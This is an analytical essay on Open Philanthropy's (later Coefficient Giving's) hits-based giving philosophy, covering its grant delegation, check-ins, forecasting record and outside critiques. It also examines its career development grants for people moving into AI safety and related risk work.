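# Hits-Based Giving and Open Philanthropy's Career Grants to People Entering AI Safety

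## Karnofsky's 2016 case for grants that will probably fail

In hits-based giving, a funder picks the grants with the highest expected value, accepts that most of them may achieve nothing, and relies on a few very large successes, the hits, to make up for the failures. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, described this as the working philosophy of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that became one of the largest funders of AI safety, meaning technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy also pays people to study for or move into careers in the field, which raises the question of whether it bets on people or on projects.

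Karnofsky left a hedge fund in 2007 to found GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with his colleague Elie Hassenfeld. By his account in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a few years later they met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who wanted to give away billions of dollars. GiveWell and the pair's foundation, Good Ventures, formed the partnership that became Open Philanthropy. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky left in April 2024. In *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Berger (2024) counted hits-based giving among Karnofsky's ideas that remained central to Open Philanthropy. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, having by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving,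 2025).

### Expected value

To find the expected value of a grant, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Open Philanthropy's own illustration compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500

Karnofsky would call two grants equally promising if they had the same expected value, even if one was more likely to fail. He doesn't favor risk for its own sake, and he would fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail only if its expected value is high enough.

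The result depends heavily on the small probability, though, and a funder can correct that estimate only slowly from experience. If the chance of success is really 2%, the risky grant prevents 100 deaths in expectation, a fifth as many as the safe one. A funder who made ten such grants would see all ten fail about 82% of the time at a 2% chance of success and about 35% of the time at 10%, so ten failures in a row would not settle which estimate was right. Karnofsky concedes that precise estimates are often impossible, and Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a later restatement, adds that the funder suspects its own guesses tend to be optimistic.

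### Three reasons to expect hits

Karnofsky begins his argument that the best grants will be risky ones with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid agricultural scientists to breed better crops for poor countries, starting in Mexico. This work led to the Green Revolution, which by the estimate he cites saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States funded legal scholarship and organisation for years with no way of predicting success, and in the political scientist Steven Teles's account they changed the American legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and leaves aside whether every effect was good.

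The historical cases are strong evidence of how much good a successful grant can do. The safe grant in the example costs $2,000 per death prevented. At that rate, saving a billion lives would justify $2 trillion of failed grants. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of the credit, its share would still justify $20 billion.

Famous philanthropic successes are close to worthless as evidence of how often grants succeed, because somebody picked them for having succeeded. Karnofsky knew this well before 2016. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) reviewed a casebook of 100 celebrated foundation projects and judged its usefulness "severely limited" by the lack of failure stories. He also noticed that 9 of the 14 cases that impressed him most dated from before 1950, although 78 of the 100 came later. He thought this might be because governments had since moved into health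 and education and left fewer openings. If so, even a correct count of past hits would overstate the chance of one today. The case studies that Coefficient Giving later commissioned from historians were again mostly of "major philanthropic success stories". In Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations*, a former staff member of Atlantic Philanthropies similarly complained that the whole sector keeps returning to the same list of "greatest hits", which few people examine with rigour.

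Karnofsky replies in a footnote that his examples do not come from a huge pool, since each donor would probably have appeared, before the famous gift, on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This helps somewhat, because a short list limits how many unlucky donors there could be for each lucky one. But nobody drew up the lists in advance, and a donor on such a list may have made any number of failed grants. In 2018 Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that the case studies were "cherry-picked" but had still persuaded him. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, had already offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the hit rate.

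Karnofsky next argues that philanthropists are better placed than anyone else to back an idea early, wait decades, and pay for many failures. They have less money than governments or investors, but they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. The political theorist Rob Reich defends foundations on similar grounds in Boston Review. He argues that companies must show quarterly results and politicians must win elections, while a foundation can run a long experiment and leave firms or the state to expand whatever works.

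Reich also acknowledges a drawback of foundations' freedom. Voters cannot remove a foundation's trustees and customers cannot take their business elsewhere, so a foundation can continue a bad bet as easily as a patient one. Foundations also do not necessarily use their freedom to take risks. Reich cites the philanthropy writer Waldemar Nielsen, who placed them more often on the "trailing edge" of change. The argument from comparative advantage therefore shows that it is sensible for philanthropists to attempt risky grants, but not how well they choose them.

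The remaining argument is an analogy with venture capital, where investors expect most companies to fail and a few to return the whole fund. Karnofsky cites *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012), an essay by a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The companies Y Combinator had funded were worth around $10 billion in total, and Dropbox and Airbnb made up about three quarters of that. Graham calculated that if a big winner returned 10,000 times the stake, an investor could back a thousand worthless companies for each winner and still end up ten times ahead.

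Graham could do this arithmetic because companies have prices. He still found it hard to learn from results, since big winners took about two years to become apparent and his one early measure, success in raising more money, was misleading. Learning from results is even harder for philanthropists. Coefficient Giving itself says that philanthropy has no single measure of value and "poor feedback loops", since a bad foundation, unlike a bad investor, need not run out of money.

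The analogy is also weak because a grant can do harm, whereas an investor can lose only the stake. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) found that early advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had plausibly stunted their own fields by courting the public before doing much technical work and by disparaging scientists in neighboring fields. A donor who had funded that publicity would plausibly have helped set those fields back. Karnofsky allows for such cases when he asks grantmakers, the staff who investigate and recommend grants, to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best.

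### The rules Karnofsky sets aside

If hits account for most of the good that grants do, any rule that would have stopped funders from backing the Green Revolution is a bad rule for this kind of giving, even if it is sensible elsewhere. Karnofsky applies this test to several practices that GiveWell's readers would have expected him to keep.

Karnofsky first drops the requirement for strong evidence. Producing such evidence takes a sustained and well-funded effort, so an idea that already has it has probably had its share of attention and money. Some work, such as research or attempts to influence policy, is also hard to test in any way that predicts success. He also drops the requirement for a high probability of success, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to justify assigning one.

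Karnofsky also doesn't defer to experts or conventional wisdom. Early work that changes expert opinion on an important topic would be a strong candidate for a hit, and a funder who waited for experts to agree would never pay for it. But he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person shared Open Philanthropy's view.

Avoiding controversy would rule out much of what Karnofsky hopes to fund, since many hits come from changing social norms or the minds of powerful people, and neglected causes often have well-organized opponents. He thinks controversy kept governments away from research on the pill, which left an opening for McCormick. He grants that spending by opposing sides may cancel out, and he counts this as some reason to prefer GiveWell's charities.

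Karnofsky objected to requiring a full written justification for every grant because having to defend each one in public would push staff towards grants that are easy to defend, which tend to have broad appeal and other funders. His example is macroeconomic stabilisation policy, which he considered enormously important, and neglected partly because it is so hard to explain. Open Philanthropy staff therefore recommended grants in internal papers, and other people wrote the public version once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

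Most uncomfortably, Karnofsky declines to put very high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy hired specialists for their connections, so some were friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive grants. Karnofsky shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He reasons that if a few grants account for most of the impact, shutting out the people whose judgement he values most could make him miss one of those grants.

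Karnofsky's test is incomplete because it considers how many hits a rule would exclude, but not how many duds it would keep out. If a funder has 1,000 proposals, 10 of them hits, and money for 100, choosing at random yields one hit on average. A crude evidence rule that wrongly rejects half the hits and correctly rejects 90% of the duds would leave 5 hits among 104 proposals, and funding 100 of those at random would yield nearly five hits on average. Graham makes the related point that although the best start-up ideas look bad, the vast majority of ideas that look bad are bad.

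Karnofsky would have to answer that he never meant to choose grants at random, and that a very well-informed person screens them better than a rule does. The case for hits-based giving then depends on who that person is.

### What takes their place

Open Philanthropy kept three general criteria for choosing where to work: importance, neglectedness and tractability. Beyond these, Karnofsky mainly asks for deep knowledge. A funder who knows a field only superficially will either duplicate what others already support or pick up projects that others turned down for good reasons. He wants the funder to know the issues, literature, organisations and people at a world-class level. If it can't, it must form a high-trust relationship with someone who can.

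Karnofsky argued that decisions should involve as few people as possible, because a compromise among many people tends to be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. In 2016 he and Tuna still had to approve every grant, but the long-term aim was for the best-informed person on each cause to decide its strategy and grants, such as Chloe Cockburn for criminal justice reform and Lewis Bollard for farm animal welfare.

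Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to recipients, arguing that Open Philanthropy should, where possible, support strong leaders with few or no strings attached rather than pay "unremarkable people/organizations to carry out plans that appeal to us". He also says grantmakers should know what other funders do and hesitate to fund anything that suits one of them, because that funder either would have paid for it a little later, so the grant would change little, or has already considered and rejected it.

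### Person Y and two kinds of trust

Karnofsky combines these principles in a sketch of the ideal grant. A trusted staff member who knows a cause deeply is eager to fund "person Y" with few or no conditions. Person Y's outlook and methods are unusual and have few admirers. The staff member can easily imagine the grant having a massive impact but doesn't think it likely. The idea sounds surprising, and perhaps unattractive, to Karnofsky. When he asks about failure modes and gaps in the case for the grant, he finds that the staff member has already thought about them.

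Karnofsky is trusting the grantmaker here, and the grantmaker is trusting Y. A funder can have one kind of trust without the other. It might let a grantmaker decide everything, and the grantmaker might then bind Y to a contract with quarterly milestones. Or a committee might choose Y by vote and then give Y the money without conditions.

The evidence behind them also differs. Karnofsky can question a grantmaker over years and many grants, and he describes easing his scrutiny as trust builds. The grantmaker may know Y far less well. In the sketch, Karnofsky tests only the grantmaker's answers, so if the grantmaker has misjudged Y's ability, a thoughtful reply about failure modes won't reveal the mistake. He says much more about earning the funder's trust than about how a grantmaker should recognise someone like Y.

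He returned to the difficulty in 2018. Almost everyone who advises a grantmaker has received the grantmaker's money or may want it later, and he repeated a joke among philanthropists that once you become one, you never again tell a bad joke. He told Wiblin and Harris that one of the worst things a grantmaker can be is someone "who people won't tell the truth to". People share the most useful information, such as who in a field is good at their work, only with those they trust, and much of it is hard to put in writing. This is a real argument for well-connected grantmakers, but it also means that outsiders, and to some degree Karnofsky and Tuna, had to take their judgements on faith.

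### Safeguards against arrogance and conflicts of interest

Karnofsky expected outsiders to see many of these grants as overconfident and underinformed, and he admitted a real risk that they would be right. He distinguished a hits-based mentality from arrogance by how staff behave. They should state their doubts, work hard to understand the case against their own ideas, and avoid implying that other people's causes are unimportant. They should also respect ordinary ethics and not deceive or coerce anyone for the sake of a promising bet. For each decision, Open Philanthropy aimed to publish the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and what readers might do to reach a confident view of their own. He warned that these write-ups would often leave readers unsure.

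Karnofsky listed five measures for dealing with conflicts of interest. Staff always disclose relevant connections to the decision-makers. They look for other viewpoints and the best counter-arguments before deciding. Key staff try to understand the most important issues themselves, so that they rely less on friends and advisers. Staff ask how their relationships might be distorting their views, and they seek input from colleagues who have no such ties. Most of these measures depend on people noticing their own bias, which is hard, but disclosure and advice from unconnected colleagues bring in someone else's judgement. Karnofsky accepted that even with these measures, Open Philanthropy would still sometimes back a grant that many of its staff's friends favoured and few outsiders did. From August 2017 it also stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations,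 so readers could no longer tell from its write-ups which grants involved such relationships.

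## How the funder delegates decisions and judges failures

Open Philanthropy built its procedures around trust in its grantmakers. *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) says that it had deliberately given great weight to individual leaders and to programme officers, the staff who run its work on each cause. In another essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky criticised the project-based approach, in which decision-makers delegate the search for grants but judge the grants themselves. He objected that the decision-maker usually knows much less than the programme officer, who in turn knows much less than the organisation asking for money.

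### Who approves a grant

Senior leadership still has formal authority over grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually writes a short note for a senior colleague, spends one to three months looking into the grant, and then sends a fuller case to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks. An outside partner such as Good Ventures carries out the legal checks and pays the money. Over 99.5% of the grants that leadership conditionally approves are funded, so leadership's approval effectively decides the matter. That figure covers only the last, mostly legal step, and doesn't show how often leaders overrule a grantmaker.

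The leaders delegate by limiting how much they question staff. By Open Philanthropy's account, in 2016 they asked new staff many questions and discussed the main disagreements, but never made anyone explain all of their thinking. They focused on the arguments that looked most important or most doubtful, and aimed to ask less as trust grew. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for discretionary grants, which skip the standard process. Coefficient Giving took one grant from proposal to approval in three days.

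In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger proposed delegating further by giving more autonomy to people lower in the organisation and shortening approvals for lower-risk grants. Coefficient Giving had already changed the approval process for a 2025 call for technical AI safety proposals so that the team could move faster. In 2025 it spent $157 million on technical AI safety across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the year before. At that volume, leaders can't know each grant well, so the quality of the portfolio depends even more on the people who investigate the grants.

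### Light check-ins

Open Philanthropy at first expected to review every grant in depth and publish its findings. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) explains why it dropped this plan. Staff instead hold an informal call with a grantee about every six months to ask what is working, what has gone wrong and what comes next.

They then look for updates, lessons and impact. An update is news that raises or lowers their expectations for the grant. A lesson is a change in the grantmaker's view of how to give well. Impact means a major milestone that staff are reasonably confident made the world better or worse, so a new paper or a filled vacancy counts only as an update. Davis expected lessons to be rare. If a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, the grantmaker has no particular reason to think the 50% estimate was wrong.

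Open Philanthropy did learn a lesson from one grant, which funded a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme placed 58 farmers, short of its goal of 150, because American farms were less interested and the visa process was worse than Open Philanthropy had expected. Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant. After it ended, two of the farms secured 59 visas for Haitian workers, so the programme may have done more lasting good than the staff had thought.

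Davis's example of impact was a set of campaigns against battery cages for hens. Four groups, with $3 million from Open Philanthropy, did most of the campaigning behind pledges from over 200 American companies, covering around 225 million hens. Davis warned that much or all of this may have been inevitable after the earliest pledges, which came before the funding.

Such clear cases were exceptions. Grantees in advocacy and science often do roughly what they promised without changing the outcome that matters, and Davis considered this normal for hits-based giving.

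The arithmetic mostly supports Davis. Suppose a grantmaker makes 20 independent grants and none is a hit. The probability of that record is:

- at a 10% hit rate, 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%
- at a 5% hit rate, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Someone who began by thinking hit rates of 5% and 10% equally likely should now put about 75% on the 5% rate. That is some evidence, but not a strong reason to replace a grantmaker, even though a 5% rate would halve the portfolio's expected value. A single hit among the 20 grants would be even weaker evidence, since it has a 27% chance at the 10% rate and a 38% chance at the 5% rate. It would take about 56 failures in a row for the record to be 20 times as likely at 5% as at 10%.

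### What could count against the policy

Hits-based giving is hard to prove wrong because a funder who expects most grants to fail can explain away a long run of failures and treat any later success as the hit it was waiting for. Light check-ins make this problem worse because they leave critics less evidence.

A grantmaker may have to wait decades to see whether a grant was a hit, but can soon see whether the grantee hired the staff it promised. Forecasting these smaller steps partly addresses the difficulty of judging grants. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*, and Davis described a renewal process in which investigators score their old predictions before asking for more money.

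*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 2,850 forecasts by Open Philanthropy staff, who had scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto measured the accuracy of those 743 with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The staff got 0.217. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

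Staff's probabilities were roughly right on average. The main exception was predictions made with over 90% confidence. Only slightly more than half of these came true, though there were just eight. Staff were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25 on this ability, called resolution. Prieto mentions that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Poor resolution is the more worrying weakness for a funder choosing among long shots, because being right on average doesn't help it pick a grant with a 10% chance of success over one with a 2% chance.

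The scores may also make the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. About half of all the forecasts covered no more than two years, and a grantmaker could score well on the forecasts without ever funding a hit.

A funder can also pool results, so that no single failure matters much. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* pools the results of ten organisations that raise money for effective charities. Together they raised about $14 million in 2025. After adjusting for the quality of the giving and for what donors would have given anyway, Coefficient Giving estimated the average return at about five times the cost. Most of the ten were meeting or beating its original forecasts. The adjustments involve judgement and the raw figures come from reported data, but a portfolio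 that returned less than it cost would still have been an obvious failure.

Pooling is easy here because the results come in dollars, but AI safety has no such unit. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets on AI "have aged really well". His view carries some weight because he had been sceptical of that work. The rapid progress of AI is good evidence that Open Philanthropy chose an important cause early, but weaker evidence that its grants made AI safer. In his letter, Berger cites the training programme MATS as an early success. MATS received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a students' side project. It started with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. This growth shows that the grant helped to build a field, but not how much harm the field will prevent.

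### The policy restated in 2025

Coefficient Giving restated its philosophy in November 2025, keeping Karnofsky's central argument and adding several checks. Like Karnofsky, it has no preference in principle between safe and risky grants, but it accepts that uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose the safer one, because its estimates may be too optimistic and failed bets have real downsides. Berger's view has shifted similarly. He wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very well-studied or very long shots, but now finds good ones in between, in areas such as policy advocacy and scientific research. He also conceded that long shots give up much of the chance to learn and adjust.

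Coefficient Giving still doesn't require strong evidence, but it now asks for clear goals and legible outputs, meaning results that someone else can recognise. It won't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. These requirements make the policy easier to prove wrong, since a grantee can plainly miss clear goals. They would also rule out some of the open-ended support that Karnofsky seemed to have in mind.

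Coefficient Giving no longer includes Karnofsky's advice to back strong leaders with few or no strings attached. It looks instead for people and teams with strong track records, because it believes past performance predicts future results. This favours an established scientist over a newcomer whom few people appreciate. Its account of delegation is also a little more cautious. Karnofsky wanted one person to decide, whereas Coefficient Giving says specialists and generalists largely shape the strategy and grants for a cause, with approval from senior leadership. It now lists forecasting among its principles, although the practice dates from the time of Karnofsky's essay. It leaves out his defence of tolerating conflicts of interest.

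Coefficient Giving names three successes. From 2017 it supported David Baker's laboratory, which had struggled to attract steady funding for its work on designing proteins with machine learning. That work helped earn Baker a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient Giving was also the first major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more housing and has since won large zoning reforms in California and New York. The third success is the cage-free campaigns it funded, which by its latest count have won commitments from over 2,700 companies and improve the lives of more than 250 million birds a year. Baker was already a leader in his field, so his grant fits the newer emphasis on track records better than it fits Karnofsky's sketch of person Y. Coefficient Giving's account of these successes doesn't repeat Davis's warning that the cage-free pledges may have been inevitable.

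Coefficient Giving describes its disappointments more vaguely than its successes. Research on gene drives, a genetic technique for suppressing mosquitoes that carry malaria, has advanced but has not yet saved lives. Advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 began well, but most of the proposed government funding never arrived. Many science projects finished without advancing their field, and others stalled. Coefficient Giving gives no sums for any of these, so a reader can't weigh the failures against the successes.

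### Attempts to test it from outside

Wildeford had proposed a way to do that for philanthropy in general. He would take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by everything they spent, including on failures. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, he would be "pretty convinced" by hits-based giving. He worried that a funder who selected projects poorly would in effect be giving at random and do no better than the average project.

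By March 2017 he had a volunteer, a budget of $2,000 and a more careful design. He planned to compare five foundations that took big risks with five that preferred proven programmes. He and a colleague would rank 40 of their grants without knowing who had made them. In August he reported that the data weren't available. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000, so the hit rate that Karnofsky's argument depends on remained unmeasured.

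Testing a single programme was more practical. Karnofsky had presented criminal justice reform as a model of deferring to one officer, Chloe Cockburn, and Open Philanthropy had described its entry into the cause as largely a "bet on Chloe". It spent about $200 million on the cause between 2013 and 2021. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) estimated how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) such spending buys. One QALY is a year of life in good health.

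He assumed that $2 billion to $20 billion would have a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by between a quarter and three quarters, 5 to 50 years sooner than otherwise. His figures, with the averages he corrected after readers spotted an error, were:

| Use of the money | Average cost per QALY | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic criminal justice reform | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |
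| Closing the Rikers Island jail | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| GiveDirectly | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $245 | $90 to $800 |

The ranges for systemic reform and the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, don't overlap, and Sempere took this as good evidence that the malaria charity was better. But the ranges depend on guesses. In the comments on *A Critical Review*, a volunteer in criminal justice reform suggested that Open Philanthropy would originally have expected a quarter of the cost and five times the chance of success. Those two changes would bring the average down to $408, better than GiveDirectly. Sempere's main model also leaves out the money governments save on prisons and any effect on crime.

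His complaint about timing is stronger, because it rests on the funder's own numbers. Open Philanthropy had been willing to pay up to $500 to avert a year in prison and $1,000 to avert a year in jail, which it counted as a hundredfold return. In 2019 it concluded that GiveWell's top charities could absorb far more money and tentatively raised its bar for new programmes to a thousandfold. By the same formula, it could then have paid only $50 for the year in prison and $100 for the year in jail. Cockburn said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy could show a return of about 250-fold on her programme, though she thought the true figure was closer to 1,000. By Sempere's count, Open Philanthropy gave about half of the $200 million after the 2019 reassessment.

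Open Philanthropy replied that much of this was necessary to leave responsibly. Grantees had turned down larger grants for fear that it would suddenly change its priorities, and good programme officers won't join a funder that may soon drop their cause. It also denied that spending had jumped in 2019. The programme's budget was steady at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, but the website listed the full amount of each multi-year grant under its first year. Sempere accepted this explanation but still wondered why the team had made so many long commitments at that time.

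The other large item was a $50 million grant, over three and a half years, to turn the programme into an independent organisation called Just Impact. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* credits Cockburn's team with influencing the field's priorities, attracting other major donors and contributing to some notable wins. The funder told Sempere that it had learned a lot from Cockburn about funding policy work, including how much an organisation's leadership matters.

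So the case is weak evidence of whether Cockburn chose good grants within her cause. Open Philanthropy left the cause because others looked better, and a programme officer is badly placed to make that comparison. Sempere points out that people who work on a cause have little incentive to look for reasons to replace it, and that a bet on a particular person is awkward to call off. To give someone other than the trusted officer a reason to raise problems, he suggested paying outsiders to find flaws in new programmes and letting them bet on whether the funder would come to regret a decision.

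### Whether trust can pass to an institution

Open Philanthropy continued after its criminal justice programme ended, but the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that had supported AI safety and other work on the long-term future since 2017, closed when its managers stepped back in August 2026. It had relied largely on part-time grantmakers whose main work was research, policy or running organisations, and they closed it instead of handing it over. One of them wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned.

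Its parent, EA Funds, launched the Transformative AI Fund on 11 August under Lowe Lundin, to build a record of its own. The old managers gave it a quarter of their remaining money, about $0.9 million, and kept control of the other $2.8 million or so because donors had entrusted it to them. They planned to spend much of this through Lightcone Commons, a platform where evaluators rank projects and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. Funders there openly place their trust in named evaluators and can drop one without shutting anything down. Conflicts of interest remain, because, as a commenter noted, many recipients in such a small field will be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

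The same manager doubted that full-time grantmaking suits the deep understanding Karnofsky wanted. In the manager's opinion, full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, rarely have deep views without many years of earlier experience, and find it hard to change direction because of past commitments. The manager doesn't support this with a comparison of results, and acknowledges that dedicated staff are better at getting through large numbers of small applications. Lewis Bollard is a counterexample, by Coefficient Giving's own account. When it hired him in 2015 to run its farm animal work full-time, it worried publicly that he was only a couple of years out of law school, but it now credits his team's grants with improving the lives of billions of animals.

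When a grantmaker leaves, an institution keeps its files, scored forecasts and legal procedures but loses that person's judgement, so a donor who keeps giving is trusting it to choose the next grantmaker well. Coefficient Giving asks its donors for this trust. Karnofsky has left, and Berger wrote that at the start of 2025 the rest of the leadership team had been in their roles for less than six months. But it is hard to judge how well a funder makes these choices, because it appoints far fewer programme leaders than it makes grants. If 20 grants are barely enough to tell a good grantmaker from a mediocre one, a handful of appointments is even weaker evidence about the people who made them.

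## How the career grants work and what is known of their results

Coefficient Giving's career grants support work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from things like advanced AI or an engineered pandemic. It chooses recipients mainly from a short written application, whereas it can watch its few programme leaders for years.

### From two scholarships to an open programme

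In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave about $159,000 over two years to two AI researchers for tuition and living costs during their degrees. In June of that year it gave $150,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. Open Philanthropy said MIRI planned to pay programmers to leave their jobs and retrain for three to six months.

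Buck Shlegeris, who took the applications at MIRI, later described the first three recipients, all of whom he had met while recruiting. Two had finished, and both had reproduced several published results in deep reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. One then found a job in AI safety, and the other went into data science, hoping to work on safety later. Two people are too few to establish a success rate.

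Open Philanthropy also ran scholarships for careers in AI policy, and Good Ventures' *Early-Career Funding for Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* lists $1.36 million for similar awards in biosecurity in 2019 and 2020. In 2020 Open Philanthropy started a broader early-career programme, mainly to fund graduate study, and directed anyone who qualified for the biosecurity awards to it instead. It later merged the two programmes, opened them to people at every career stage and renamed them career development and transition funding. It still expected a large share of the grants to be for graduate study.

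Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists about $1.77 million over two years for the February 2021 awards. For February 2022, Open Philanthropy listed about $4.83 million, also over two years. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives the most recent total, $7.49 million for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. Open Philanthropy had put that total at $6.76 million in November 2024.

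Neither organisation says whether the $7.49 million includes the February 2022 awards. The three entries total about $9.3 million if it does and about $14.1 million if it doesn't. Not all of this money is for AI safety, since the programme also supports biosecurity and other work on the long-term future.

The career grants are a small part of what the team behind them gives away. The team, which tries to increase the number of capable people working on catastrophic risks, gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal's (2026) *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Even if all $7.49 million in career grants had gone out that year, they would have been less than 5% of the team's giving.

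### One application from start to finish

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives nine examples of people who might seek funding. One is a person with a recent doctorate in physics who wants six months to learn machine learning and try some projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Others include a student who wants to attend law school before working in government and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety.

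The physicist can live in any country and apply at any time. The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV of up to two pages, academic transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Coefficient Giving may consult outside advisers or hold a short video interview. It aims to decide within six weeks, and may decide sooner for someone who needs an early answer. It has no quota, and funds any application that meets its general standard.

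Coefficient Giving wants evidence of ability and of serious thought about catastrophic risks. It accepts plans that are "uncertain or even unlikely to work out", as long as the applicant can explain in reasonable detail how the new career might reduce those risks. This applies Karnofsky's tolerance of failure to a single person, but with much less investigation. A grantmaker spends one to three months on a standard grant, but has only 500 words of prose and a CV to assess a career grant applicant.

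Coefficient Giving also looks for applicants who can't find enough funding elsewhere, or whose other funding comes with serious restrictions, such as heavy teaching duties. It may turn down a strong candidate who already has equivalent support. This rule prevents it from paying for what another funder would have covered, but it addresses only part of a grant's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. For example, a physicist who would have entered the field anyway, half a year later, could still qualify.

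Once the grant starts, the physicist must report any other income, including wages and fellowships, and a student must report changes in enrolment. Coefficient Giving may then change the amount or length of the grant. The grant pays for entry into a career or a change of direction and isn't a standing research salary, so after six months the physicist needs a job or another funder.

### The risk of leaving a job

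Mathieu Putz, who worked on the team behind the grants, described the programme in an online discussion. A critic of Open Philanthropy replied that people should not quit their jobs for a promise of one year's funding. The critic argued that changing careers usually takes longer than that, and that a second year of funding might depend on how well the recipient suited the politics and reputation of the funder and its donors. The critic recommended negotiating for two or three years, or finding a second funder first.

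Putz answered that the grants are one-off by default and that most recipients seem to know this, since few apply again. Most grants last less than a year, and the main exception is grants for doctorates. Staff sometimes tell independent researchers that a renewal is unlikely. He guessed that most recipients find a paid position in less than a year.

The reply addresses the fear of broken promises, because the programme doesn't promise a second year, but grantees still face a financial risk. Putz's guess would hold for someone who has a six-month grant and finds work after ten months, yet that person would have no income for four months. Applicants with savings or an employer who will hold their job open can bear this much more easily than those with neither, which probably affects who applies.

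In a comment on Bergal's essay, a reader proposed a kind of insurance for a related group, people who leave a job to start organisations that train or recruit others for AI safety. Coefficient Giving would guarantee them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years if they failed and couldn't find other decent work. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, though the reader expected most people to find a job within months. The rules of the career grants include no such protection.

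### Less per dollar, more per hour

Claire Zabel, who led the team, explained in 2022 why it funded people this way. She thought that paying people directly tended to achieve less per dollar than many other ways of reaching newcomers. She compared it with 80,000 Hours, an organisation whose full-time advisers help people find careers that do more good. But a scholarship needs much less time from people able to do such work, and their time was scarce too because they could often do other important work.

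The choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Here are two invented programmes, where the hours include both grantmakers' and grantees' time:

| | Advice service | Direct grants |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $1 million | $1 million |
| Scarce staff time | 4,000 hours | 500 hours |
| People moved into useful careers | 20 | 10 |
| People per $1 million | 20 | 10 |
| People per 1,000 hours | 5 | 20 |

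The advice service is twice as good per dollar, but the grants are four times as good per hour. To choose between them, a funder has to put a price on an hour. If an hour is worth *v* dollars, each person costs $50,000 + 200*v* through the advice service and $100,000 + 50*v* through the grants. These are equal when *v* is about $333, and above that the grants cost less per person. Zabel wanted such a conversion rate but had none she trusted, so she used output per hour as a rule of thumb.

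It was a reasonable rule for 2022. Her team of four had committed about $60 million the year before, and she believed useful projects lacked people more than money. Another large funder, the FTX Future Fund, was also taking applications. That fund closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund has since closed too. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that a "chaotic macro environment" had led Open Philanthropy to revise its priorities and expand its work on catastrophic risks.

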